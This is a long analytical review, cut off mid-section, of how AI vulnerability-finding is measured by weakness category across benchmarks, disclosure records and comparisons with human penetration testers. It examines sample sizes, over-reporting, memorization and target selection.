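Tool G had the second-highest coverage of the eight tools but found only 2% of the flaws in the categories it covered. Tool F had the lowest coverage and the highest recall. Anyone using a coverage map to choose between them would have picked Tool G.

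Juliet's programs are also much simpler than real software. The same exposition tested the tools on publicly reported vulnerabilities in Asterisk, which runs telephone systems, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Recall was generally lower than on Juliet, although one tool did better. In a 2009 study described in the article, Kupsch and Miller compared static analysers with an in-depth manual review. The tools found simple coding mistakes but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or design.

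The next exposition, which ran from 2018 to 2023, used larger programs. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) found that recall for buffer errors ranged from 2% to 14% among the tools that found any. In Wireshark, most of these tools found between 21% and 33% of the pointer errors, which involve using an invalid memory address, but they found almost none in a set of programs that DARPA had commissioned for a 2016 contest. So success rates within one category can vary widely between programs, and real programs aren't always harder than those written for a contest.

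The tools also tended to find injected flaws more often than existing ones, partly because the injected flaws were simpler. A tool could recognise some of them from surface features. For example, the researchers created SQL injection flaws by replacing a safe method of building database queries with an unsafe one. The corrected versions used the safe method, so a tool could tell flawed code from corrected code by the method's name, without working out whether the program had made the input safe. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the injected flaws weren't realistic enough and advised buyers to test tools on their own code.

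Language models don't depend on fixed rules, so they may cope better with unfamiliar code, but a similar gap has appeared with them. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could decide which of a static analyser's warnings were real. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On small test programs from OWASP, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 and Grok 4 scored 0.912. On warnings from seven real projects, Gemini fell to 0.372 while Grok scored 0.923. Both models are now old, and Grok's result shows that a drop isn't inevitable. But the scores on the test programs didn't predict which model would have one.

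### What varies inside a category

Two flaws can both be classified as missing authorization (CWE-862) but require different knowledge to find. In one application, every page starts with the same permission check except for one where the programmer forgot it. A careful reader could spot the omission without knowing what the application is for. In a hospital's records system, whether a nurse may open a patient's file might depend on the ward, the shift and whether access to that file is restricted. A reader would have to know the hospital's rules to notice a missing check there.

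*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this variation matters. The researchers collected 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. All have CVE records, and together they span 39 CWE types. Ten inexpensive models each examined the code four times, under two sets of conditions. The researchers told the models which files to examine but not what was wrong with them. An AI judge gave credit only if a report identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and harm as the CVE record.

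The best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities over its four passes, or 68%, with a 95% interval from 58.5% to 76.9%. The median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript, compared with 63% in PHP and 31% in C. The same pattern held within one family of weaknesses, the 37 authorization and authentication flaws. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each of these flaws in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Testing only on JavaScript would have made the models seem much better at this family than testing only on C.

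Language may not be the cause, though. The C projects are OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server, which other software relies on for encryption or communication, while the other projects are web applications. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in the web applications, the given files usually show where outside input enters, whereas in C the evidence is often spread over many parts of the program. Larger files also made vulnerabilities harder to find, even among the C projects.

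*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), or VLoc Bench, supports the same conclusion. It tested 27 models on finding 500 past vulnerabilities in 290 projects, which ranged in size from 12 kilobytes to 840 megabytes. The median fix changed three files, and about one in seven changed ten or more. Vulnerabilities were easier to find in projects with most of their code in a few large files, while CWE category and severity barely predicted success.

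That result is weaker than it sounds. The analysis sorted CWE entries into a few broad groups, such as memory and input validation, so it could have missed differences between individual entries, and it explained only about 19% of the variation in scores. Still, if a project's layout predicts success better than the category does, success on a few tasks from small, tidy projects is poor evidence of ability across the rest of their category.

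### What one pass can prove

Even without this variation, success on a few tasks would be weak evidence. Suppose a benchmark's n tasks are a random sample from a category, and the system would solve a share p of all tasks in that category. The probability that it solves all n is then pⁿ. If it does, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals 5%, which is 0.05 to the power 1/n, or just 5% when there is one task.

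A system that can solve only one in twenty of the flaws in a category still has a 5% chance of passing a single test, so one pass rules out only success rates below 5%. The table gives the lower bound for more consecutive passes.

| Tasks, all solved | Lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If a model fails one task, it takes 46 tasks instead of 29 to support a claim of a 90% success rate. Few categories in broad benchmarks have close to that many tasks. Most CWE types in CWE-bench have only one. Cross-site scripting, the most common type in HoF-Bench, has nine, so a model that found all nine would have a lower bound of 72% on its success rate.

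Repeating the same task doesn't solve this problem, because it adds very little information about the rest of the category. Simecek and colleagues tested this by fitting statistical models to their results, and the models fitted much better when they allowed repeated attempts on the same vulnerability to have similar outcomes. Four successes on one vulnerability are therefore weaker evidence of ability across the category than one success on each of four vulnerabilities.

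Repeated attempts show how reliable a system is, which matters to anyone who plans to run it only once. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a vulnerability in at least one of four passes, it missed it in at least one other pass 62% of the time. On average, a single pass found 68% of what four passes found. A benchmark that marks a category as covered after any success hides this inconsistency. A system with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four.

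The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Benchmark tasks almost never are, because researchers choose vulnerabilities they can reproduce and grade. HoF-Bench's selection is particularly favourable to AI, since AI systems had already found every vulnerability in it. The 68% is a share of those 95 vulnerabilities, and the share of all vulnerabilities in the eight projects could be much lower.

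### Naming the category is easier than finding the flaw

A large web application probably has a missing permission check somewhere, so a system that reports "this project contains an authorization flaw" could be right without having found one. If a benchmark gave credit for naming the right category, a system could get a perfect score in every category by reporting all of them for every project.

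VLoc Bench avoids this by giving each model a standard description of one CWE entry. The model then has to name the files that contain the flaw. It can read and search the project but can't run or change anything. The answer key is the set of files that developers changed to fix the vulnerability, excluding tests and documentation.

The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average F1 of 0.229. For 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models named a single correct file. The limit of 15 search commands per task was strict, and some of the files changed in a fix may not have contained the flaw. Newer models would probably do better. Even so, telling a model exactly which type of weakness to look for was seldom enough for it to find the flaw.

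*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires more precise locations. It contains 184 published security advisories from 23 popular open-source projects. Because attackers can often reach the same flaw in several ways, the advisories break down into 408 entries. Each entry records where outside input enters the program, where the harm occurs and the steps between them. An agent gets the advisory's title and description, and receives credit only if it places both ends of the path within five lines of the recorded locations.

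On the 31 advisories with the longest paths, the best combination of model and agent software found 7 (22.6%). It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which found only 3 with different agent software. Ji and colleagues tested no leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these results don't show the best that AI could do in August 2026. They are more useful for showing where agents went wrong. In 27% of the failures, the agent didn't reach the right file at either end of the path. In another 30%, it reached at least one correct file but neither of the correct lines.

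In a separate test, agents received the point where input enters and had to find where the harm occurs. The table shows how much their success depended on the standard used to judge it.

| Agent software and model | Right file | Within five lines |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M3 | 46.5% | 23.3% |

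Under the stricter standard, the first agent's score fell by two-thirds, and it dropped from first to last of the three. Coverage maps based on files and on lines could therefore give different results for both how capable an agent is and which agent is better.

The strictest standard, which requires an agent to match the location in the answer key, can be unfair when the flaw is a missing check. The check might reasonably belong in several places, and an agent that names one could fail because the answer key lists another. HoF-Bench is more flexible because it uses a judge to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw. However, the judge is an AI model from the same company as several of the models it graded, and no human audited its decisions.

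The three benchmarks also give away different parts of the answer, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | What the AI is told | What it has to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoF-Bench | Which files to examine | The flaw, its cause and its effect | 65 of 95, in four passes |
| VLoc Bench | The CWE type | The files | Average F1 of 0.229 |
| VulnGym, longest paths | The advisory's title and description | Both ends of the path, within five lines | 7 of 31 |

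A security reviewer who opens an unfamiliar project usually has none of this information. Success on any of these tests shows part of the ability the reviewer needs.

### How false positives raise a score

If a benchmark counts only the known flaws that a system finds, the system can raise its score by reporting more. Suppose a system reports a missing permission check on every page without an obvious one. It will find most of the real cases and appear very good at that category, but anyone using its reports would have to sort through many false ones.

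VLoc Bench measures part of this problem by repeating each task on the repaired version of the project, where the correct answer is to report nothing. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 named at least one file in 72% of the repaired projects. Antares-3B, a small model trained for this kind of search, almost matched GPT-5.5's score for finding files but reported something in 97% of the repaired projects. If a model earned credit only when it also reported nothing on the repaired version, GPT-5.5 could succeed on at most 28% of the tasks.

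Some of those reports may be correct, because a project can have a second flaw of the same type that nobody has recorded. Priyanshu and colleagues count every report on a repaired project as false, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower than these figures suggest. But judging models only by whether they report nothing on repaired projects would overstate some models' ability. Granite-4.0-1B, another small model, reported nothing on any repaired project, but it didn't find any of the original flaws either.

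In VulnGym's test of finding where harm occurs, Claude Code with GLM-5.2 had the best score by line, but only 5.2% of the locations it proposed matched one in the answer key. That is about nineteen proposals for each match. HoF-Bench's models averaged three or four distinct reports for each vulnerability they rediscovered. Simecek and colleagues didn't check whether the unmatched reports described real flaws, so the benchmark measures recall but not precision.

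The effect probably varies across a coverage map. Some weaknesses have an obvious sign, such as an outdated encryption method, and a system can report every instance without distinguishing the ones that matter. Comparing a system's results on each flawed program and its corrected version, as NIST did with Juliet, makes it much harder to score well this way. But the comparison only works if the two versions closely resemble each other, as the database example showed.

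### How remembered fixes raise a score

Most benchmarks use vulnerabilities that are already public. A model's training data may include the vulnerable code, the advisory and the fix. The model could then identify the flaw by matching the project to that data, even if it could not find the same weakness in unfamiliar code.

For example, suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of the tasks in a category and can solve 40% of the rest by examining the code. It will score 58% (30% from memory and 28% from analysis), but its success rate on new software would be 40%. Famous vulnerabilities are probably easier to memorize because more has been written about them, so memorization may inflate scores most in categories that contain many of them.

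Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. That protection weakens whenever a company releases a model with more recent training data. Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. *N-Day-Bench*, by mufeedvh, describes a benchmark that takes new cases from public advisories every month.

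Both approaches make it harder to get enough tasks in each category. Ji and colleagues began with 3,632 serious advisories, but only 184 remained after they selected recent ones in popular projects and removed those they couldn't match to vulnerable code. Dividing 184 among even a few dozen categories leaves only a handful in each. VLoc Bench has more tasks because it goes back to 2016, but 479 of its 500 vulnerabilities were public before 2026.

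Models can't necessarily solve old tasks from memory. Most of the vulnerabilities in VLoc Bench had been public for some time, yet models scored poorly on it. They received only a general description of a weakness, with no CVE number or advisory text that could help them recall a particular case. Memorization therefore seems to have helped little there, though it may still account for some of the successes. HoF-Bench's CVE records are also public, and Simecek and colleagues say they can't rule out that memorization affected the results. Injecting new vulnerabilities is another way to reduce this effect, and the similar scores on CWE-bench's public and held-out tasks are a good sign for that method.

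### What many varied tasks can support

With enough varied tasks, researchers can still make a useful claim about a system's success rate within a category, as long as they say which flaws, software and conditions the claim covers.

The NIST team set out three requirements for a good set of tests: realistic code, many different flaws of each type, and a known location for every flaw. Each kind of test in the fifth exposition met only two of them. Juliet had many flaws in known places, but its code was unrealistic. The CVE cases were real flaws in known places, but there were too few of them. Large real programs contained plenty of flaws, but recall couldn't be calculated because nobody knew where all of them were.

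Some categories have enough tasks to estimate a success rate and to compare large projects with small ones. VLoc Bench has 53 tasks for uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) and 45 for improper input validation (CWE-20), though most of its 147 types have far fewer. CyberGym averages 54 per type of crash. Having more tasks doesn't make them representative, however, and a broad entry like CWE-20 may need many more than a narrow one. Iranmanesh and colleagues recommend treating results based on a small set of CWE categories as "relative indicators" of what a model is good at, which seems about right.

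In HoF-Bench, one model found all 24 of the JavaScript vulnerabilities over four passes. By the calculation above, that would give a lower bound of 88%. But the bound applies only to vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had already found, in files that the researchers had selected. The model was also the best of ten, so it may have been lucky. Three of the four web applications are written mainly in PHP, so most or all of the 24 vulnerabilities probably come from the fourth, WeKan. The result is good evidence that the model could find more flaws of this sort in WeKan, but weaker evidence that it could find them in other JavaScript applications.

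## What kinds of vulnerability does AI find in real software?

Benchmarks test AI on vulnerabilities that people have chosen. By late 2026, AI systems had also found thousands of new vulnerabilities in software that people use, and several organisations had compared some of these with vulnerabilities found in other ways. Those found by AI include an unusually large share of memory errors, as many benchmarks do. This could mean that AI is better at finding memory errors, or that people mostly ask it to search the kind of software that contains them.

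### Google's comparison

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 and compares those that AI probably discovered with the rest. CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, so the researchers had to identify the AI group themselves.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities in the AI group could lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code on someone else's machine over a network. The AI group also had fewer low-risk flaws. The table combines Markovic's figures with high-risk figures from *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report.

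| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

The two groups differ mainly in their shares of low-risk and medium-risk flaws, while their shares of high-risk flaws are almost the same. The ratings are Google's own and cover January to August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). News reports on the study omit the number of vulnerabilities in the AI group, so readers can't tell from them how precise the percentages are.

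Remote code execution is also a consequence rather than a weakness. Both out-of-bounds writes and command injection can lead to it. One of Google's examples is CVE-2026-1731, a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent called Hacktron discovered. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show which CWE categories AI finds most. Antipov reports that agents more often find memory corruption and logic errors that static analysers miss, but gives no share for either.

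About 5,000 of the comparison group's CVE records from the first eight months of 2026 mentioned the Linux kernel. Antipov notes that some open-source projects assign CVE numbers automatically, which can inflate the totals. If many of those records describe minor flaws, AI's finds would look more serious by comparison.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems", more than AI's abilities. Researchers use agents to examine important components, including C and C++ libraries and hypervisors (the software that keeps virtual machines apart). Serious flaws are more likely there than in an average program, whether a person or an AI is looking.

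### Securin's breakdown by type

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), published by the security vendor Securin, sorts vulnerabilities by CWE family. It compares 186 vulnerabilities publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 CVE records from 2026 up to that point, and with the 1,654 records that had a public exploit.

The article gives two different sets of percentages for the same comparison, one in its summary and one in its main text.

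| Share of CWE labels | Found by AI | With a public exploit | All 2026 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, summary | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, main text | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection, summary | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Injection, main text | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

Verma doesn't explain the discrepancy. Securin may have updated its data or changed which CWE entries it counted in each family, since the size of the AI group also varies between 185 and 186. The summary also describes AI's finds as five times as likely to have a public exploit, but the rates given, 15.6% and 4.10%, make them just under four times as likely.

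Both sets of figures show the same overall pattern, though. Memory corruption is about three times as common among the flaws AI finds as among all records, and injection is about a fifth as common. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large, since a flaw labelled as the wrong type of memory error would still count as memory corruption.

Verma's argument that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are not "humans but faster" holds only if AI searched the same mix of software as everyone else. Verma reasons that if AI were only speeding up human work, the vulnerabilities it finds would resemble those in the wider record. But a team of people who spent a year examining only C libraries would also report many memory errors and little SQL injection.

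### What counts as discovered by AI

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, counted 1,061 AI finds, more than five times as many as Securin, which published its figure at around the same time. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reached that total by combining VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The report doesn't divide the 1,061 by type, so readers can't tell whether memory vulnerabilities make up as large a share of them as they do of Securin's group.

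The two companies also differ on how often attackers exploit what AI finds. Four of Securin's 185 (2.16%) were on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 0.52% of all 2026 records. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 (1.3%) and considered this close to the overall rate of 1.4%. However, that overall rate is the number of vulnerabilities newly added to VulnCheck's exploited list, including older ones, divided by the number of CVE records published in the same six months. It therefore isn't the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and the two results may be less contradictory than they look. With only four and fourteen cases, neither result is much evidence about particular types of vulnerability.

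It is hard to tell which flaws to credit to AI, partly because people and AI often work together. VulnCheck describes a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program, that Naveen Sunkavally discovered with help from Claude, which he always has take a first pass at the code. One list might credit this flaw to AI, and another to a person. By contrast, in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the company AISLE writes that humans choose the targets and oversee its system but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery".

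Missing credit also affects the comparison group. If a company finds a flaw with AI but credits only its security team, the flaw counts as a human discovery. When these uncredited flaws resemble the ones credited to AI, they make the human and AI groups look more alike than they are. If they are mostly of other types, the credited flaws could give quite a wrong impression of what AI finds.

### Anthropic's dashboard

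The largest public record from a single developer is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, usually in private.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
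| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but almost two-thirds of the reports sent to maintainers did not go through that review and may include false positives. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported vulnerabilities. The company also lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

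Even fewer findings have reached the public record. The findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisory numbers, and one finding can have both. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

The dashboard does not break the 5,087 down by type. Anthropic reveals a finding's project and type only after a waiting period that gives maintainers time to fix the flaw. The dashboard does list 95 published CVE records with a type for each, using its own names instead of CWE numbers. In 65 of them, or 68%, the program reads or writes outside a buffer or uses memory after freeing it. Only six are injection flaws, including one case of cross-site scripting.

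That is weaker support for Securin's result than it looks, because of where the flaws were. FreeRDP, LibreOffice, Wireshark and wolfSSL, all written in C or C++, account for 44 of the 95 records. Another 14 concern web and server applications in languages that manage memory automatically, such as PHP, JavaScript and Go. The table separates those 14 from the rest.

| Type of flaw | Web and server applications in memory-safe languages | Other software, mostly C and C++ |
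|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or use of freed memory | 0 | 65 |
| Injection | 5 | 1 |
| Authentication and authorization | 4 | 1 |
| Cryptography, certificates and signatures | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 81 |

Injection and access-control flaws make up nine of the 14 flaws in the first column and two of the 81 in the second, so the same family of models found very different mixes of flaws in different kinds of software. The first column is a small sample, and its languages rule out most memory errors. But that column alone doesn't show that most of the flaws AI found were memory errors.

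### Better at memory errors, or sent to look for them?

For any category, the number of published AI finds depends on four things. It is roughly

n = p × r × c × d

where p is the number of vulnerabilities in the software that AI searched, r is AI's recall, c is the share of its finds that somebody confirms, and d is the share of confirmed finds that reach the public record with credit to AI. Securin and Google measured differences in n. The claim that AI is better at some categories is about r.

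Suppose an AI system searches software containing 800 memory errors and 200 injection flaws, and finds 10% of each, or 80 memory errors and 20 injection flaws. If people confirm and publish all 80 memory errors but only 10 of the injection flaws, 89% of the published vulnerabilities will be memory errors, even though the system is equally good at finding both.

A good deal of evidence suggests that p matters. AISLE's post lists Linux, curl, OpenSSL and SQLite among its targets, all written in C. But AISLE's system also found the 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, which came mostly from web applications and included 37 authorization and authentication flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger security skills than its predecessors, could find new flaws in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so". Operating systems and browsers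 contain a great deal of C and C++.

The makers of such software have many memory errors to find in the first place. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US organisations in spring 2026. Memory-safety flaws made up 36.3% of the Glasswing firms' CVE records from January 2024 to September 2026, compared with 19.8% for Mosk's comparison group of other firms outside China and 17.3% for all CVE records. These figures include flaws that people found, and most of the period came before the firms had Mythos. However, the firms' disclosures rose sharply once they had it, so AI probably found some of the flaws behind the 36.3%.

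That share is well above the average but still below the 50.1% or 57.7% that Securin reported for AI. The remaining gap could reflect differences between the studies rather than AI being especially good at finding memory errors. The two studies may define memory errors differently, and Securin's AI group didn't come only from Glasswing firms. Vulnerabilities found in C libraries alone could easily include a higher share of memory errors.

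Searches of other software have found quite different mixes of flaws. *Issues found*, from the security company Trail of Bits, lists flaws from an AI-assisted search of 70 open-source codebases, with 2,036 potential bugs reported and 466 fixes merged. The flaws listed for Scapy, a Python tool for handling network traffic, include skipping certificate checks, accepting unsigned requests, and many ways to make the software stop working. Those listed for GPAC, a media program written in C, are buffer overflows and similar errors. The list also includes a flaw in a library for Ethereum contracts that would let someone withdraw pooled funds repeatedly.

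A study of repairs, rather than discoveries, found the opposite skew. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) compared 469 GitHub security advisories whose fixes publicly credited an AI coding agent with 13,199 other advisories. Path traversal, code injection, missing authentication and server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for an attacker) were more common in the AI group, while cross-site scripting was less common. The researchers caution that this may reflect which projects adopted coding agents early. Google gives a similar caution about discoveries.

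### The effect of what people can confirm

Ease of confirmation, c in the formula, probably adds to the skew here as it does in benchmarks, because sanitizers can confirm memory errors but not permission flaws. Several titles on Anthropic's list look like sanitizer reports, naming a heap buffer overflow and the line of code where it occurred. Outside firms also have to reproduce each finding they review, and Anthropic says this human work limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings, which would favour memory errors if Claude or the firms tend to rate those as more severe.

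AI systems also report flaws that a sanitizer can't detect. Thirteen of the 95 records concern the encryption library wolfSSL, and seven of these are mistakes in cryptography or in checking certificates and signatures. One would have allowed an attacker to forge certificates for any website. CyberGym's wolfSSL tasks test only memory safety, so they would not have shown that AI can find such mistakes.

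Confirmation is also hard to separate from skill. An agent that suspects a memory error can run the program, see whether it crashes and try again. It gets no such clear signal when it suspects that a nurse shouldn't be able to open a particular file. Quick feedback would help the agent find more memory errors, raising r as well as c. AI may therefore really be better at finding memory errors, partly because they are easy to check.

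Benchmarks give some evidence about r, because everyone searches the same software, but their results disagree. On CWE-bench, the leading agent did better in C and C++ than any agent did in Python. On HoF-Bench, the models found a far smaller share of the vulnerabilities in C than in JavaScript. Neither result separates the effect of memory errors from other differences between the projects, but together they make it hard to argue that AI is generally better at finding vulnerabilities in C.

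AI doesn't seem to need a different method for each kind of target. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes one workflow that found vulnerabilities in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, firmware and web applications. This supports the view that people's choice of target explains much of the mix of vulnerabilities AI finds, but it doesn't show that the agents found an equal share of the flaws in each target.

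My reading of all this would be too strong if it said that target choice explained everything.

### Flaws missing from the record

The published finds are also a small and delayed sample of what AI has found. In June 2026, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its current reporting rate. Claude has since produced possible vulnerabilities faster than Anthropic has reported them, so the number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,000 in June to about 33,000 in November, though many of these may be duplicates or false alarms.

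Delays in publication could change the mix of published vulnerability types as well as the total number. A missing length check may take one line to fix, while a badly designed permission system may take months. If maintainers publish the easy fixes first, the early record will overrepresent simple flaws. It is unclear whether this has happened with Claude's finds, because the types of the unpublished ones are still secret.

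Some flaws that AI finds will never appear in CVE records, because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting CVE numbers, as Markovic reports. Many of those services are web applications, where one would expect permission and injection flaws rather than memory errors. Flaws that people find are left out for the same reason, so the omission biases the comparison only if AI and people devote different shares of their work to such services.

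AI may also be changing which code human researchers search. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. If the code they left has more memory errors than the code they moved to, humans will report fewer memory errors. The difference between what AI and humans find would then grow, even if neither's abilities had changed.

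Two searchers can also find the same flaw, and only one may get credit in the record. Garrity noted that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. For several other findings, the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so someone else may have found those flaws first.

Anthropic's dashboard should eventually allow a better count by type. For each of 7,349 findings, the company has published a cryptographic fingerprint of a record that includes the type of flaw. Once Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders can use the fingerprints to check whether the records have been altered. But the list covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it doesn't show which software Claude searched without finding anything.

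## How has AI been compared with human experts?

A list of flaws that AI has found doesn't show how many of them a skilled person would also have found. That requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. Most of the baselines that researchers have collected since 2024 come from penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. AI did better than most of these people, but nearly all the results combine many kinds of weakness into one total.

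### What a fair baseline needs

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people, recommends giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. For the human side, it proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This suits tests of general mental abilities, but most adults couldn't find a single vulnerability, so researchers setting a security baseline have to use experts and say what they are expert in. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, a report that calls its participants experts should give their number, qualifications and specific fields, and explain how the researchers recruited them.

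Time and tools should be comparable too. Many experts now work with AI, so researchers have to decide whether to allow it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing research experiments, gave both sides the same amount of time and computing power, and barred the human experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This measures human ability alone, so it may be less useful to a company choosing between an AI system and its present reviewers, who may well use AI already. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 hacking contest had AI agents.

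The result of comparing AI with human experts can depend on how findings are counted. One reviewer may report the same missing check on ten pages as ten flaws, while another reports it once. A professional may leave out trivial problems that an AI system lists. A fair comparison applies the same counting rule to both and also records false reports.

Some definitions of "expert" don't include recall. *SoK*, a review of published evidence (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), rates an AI system as expert if its reports hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published an expert rate. It uses this measure, precision, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system has missed in real software. By this standard, agents working alone reached expert level at discovering vulnerabilities in August 2025. But a tester who reports only five flaws, all of them real,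 and misses fifty others would still have perfect precision.

### Average, best and specialist

A study's choice of experts matters. In a hypothetical example, three testers search the same software, which contains ten memory errors and ten missing permission checks.

| Searcher | Memory errors found | Missing checks found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Tester B | 2 | 8 | 10 |
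| Tester C | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Average of the three | 5.7 | 6 | 11.7 |
| AI system | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The AI system beats the testers' average in both categories and has the highest total. It does at least as well in each category as Tester C, the best tester overall. But Tester A finds more memory errors than the system, and Tester B finds more missing checks. The recall claim depends on how the system compares with A on memory errors and with B on missing checks. Pooling the testers' findings sets an even higher standard, because each tester may find flaws that the others miss.

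How AI compares with human experts can depend on which teams are compared. In a November 2025 contest, Hack The Box, a security-training company, gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and teams that used AI. Pogorelec reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

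*TasteVal* comes closer to a specialist standard, though its tasks are outside security. It recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks, had at least two attempt each one, and used the best attempt as the baseline. That baseline partly reflects luck. If two experts each have a 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of them will solve it 75% of the time. An AI system as good as either expert would solve it 50% of the time in a single attempt, so it would appear to be worse than both.

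### XBOW's comparison and its bug-bounty ranking

One of the first direct comparisons came from XBOW, a company that sells an AI system for penetration testing. In 2024, it paid outside firms to create 104 vulnerable web applications. XBOW (2024) gave the firms a list of vulnerability classes to cover and let them design the applications. Each application contained a "flag", hidden text that a tester could reach only by exploiting a vulnerability.

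Five professional testers, from junior to principal level, had 40 hours to capture as many flags as they could across 104 challenges. XBOW reports that its system solved 85% of the challenges in 28 minutes. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, also solved 85%, and the next-best person solved 59%. Forty hours allows about 23 minutes per challenge, so some of the human failures may have come from lack of time.

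Together, the five people solved 91 challenges (87.5%), which XBOW describes as only slightly more than its system alone. The system solved about 88 and failed 16. These totals mean that the people solved at least three of those 16, and possibly all of them.

One participant said that the challenges included almost every class of vulnerability, especially those in the OWASP Top 10. XBOW had the information to compare people and AI by type of weakness but published results only by difficulty. Muttis did best on the hard challenges, followed by the AI system, which did best on the easy and medium ones.

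XBOW then moved to real software through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to report vulnerabilities, often for money. According to the blog post *XBOW AI Review* (2026), the system reached first place on the platform's US leaderboard, and a person reviewed every report before submission. Lbath and colleagues found that companies had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports genuine by about June 2025. The blog post gives a lower overall accuracy of about 37.5%, perhaps because it includes reports that companies hadn't yet judged.

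XBOW's ranking was a real achievement, but a leaderboard isn't a controlled comparison. Participants choose their own targets and work very different hours, and a system that can test many websites at once has an advantage. The ranking also doesn't show how many flaws XBOW missed on any site, or whether a specialist in one type of flaw would have found more flaws of that type.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

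In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on a live network. They paid ten penetration testers $2,000 each to search a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and gave AI agents the same target and the same kind of workstation. One system was their own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other agents to investigate several leads at once.

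The researchers scored ten hours of work by each person and each of two versions of ARTEMIS. Findings earned points for severity and for the skill needed to detect and exploit them. The table shows some of the results.

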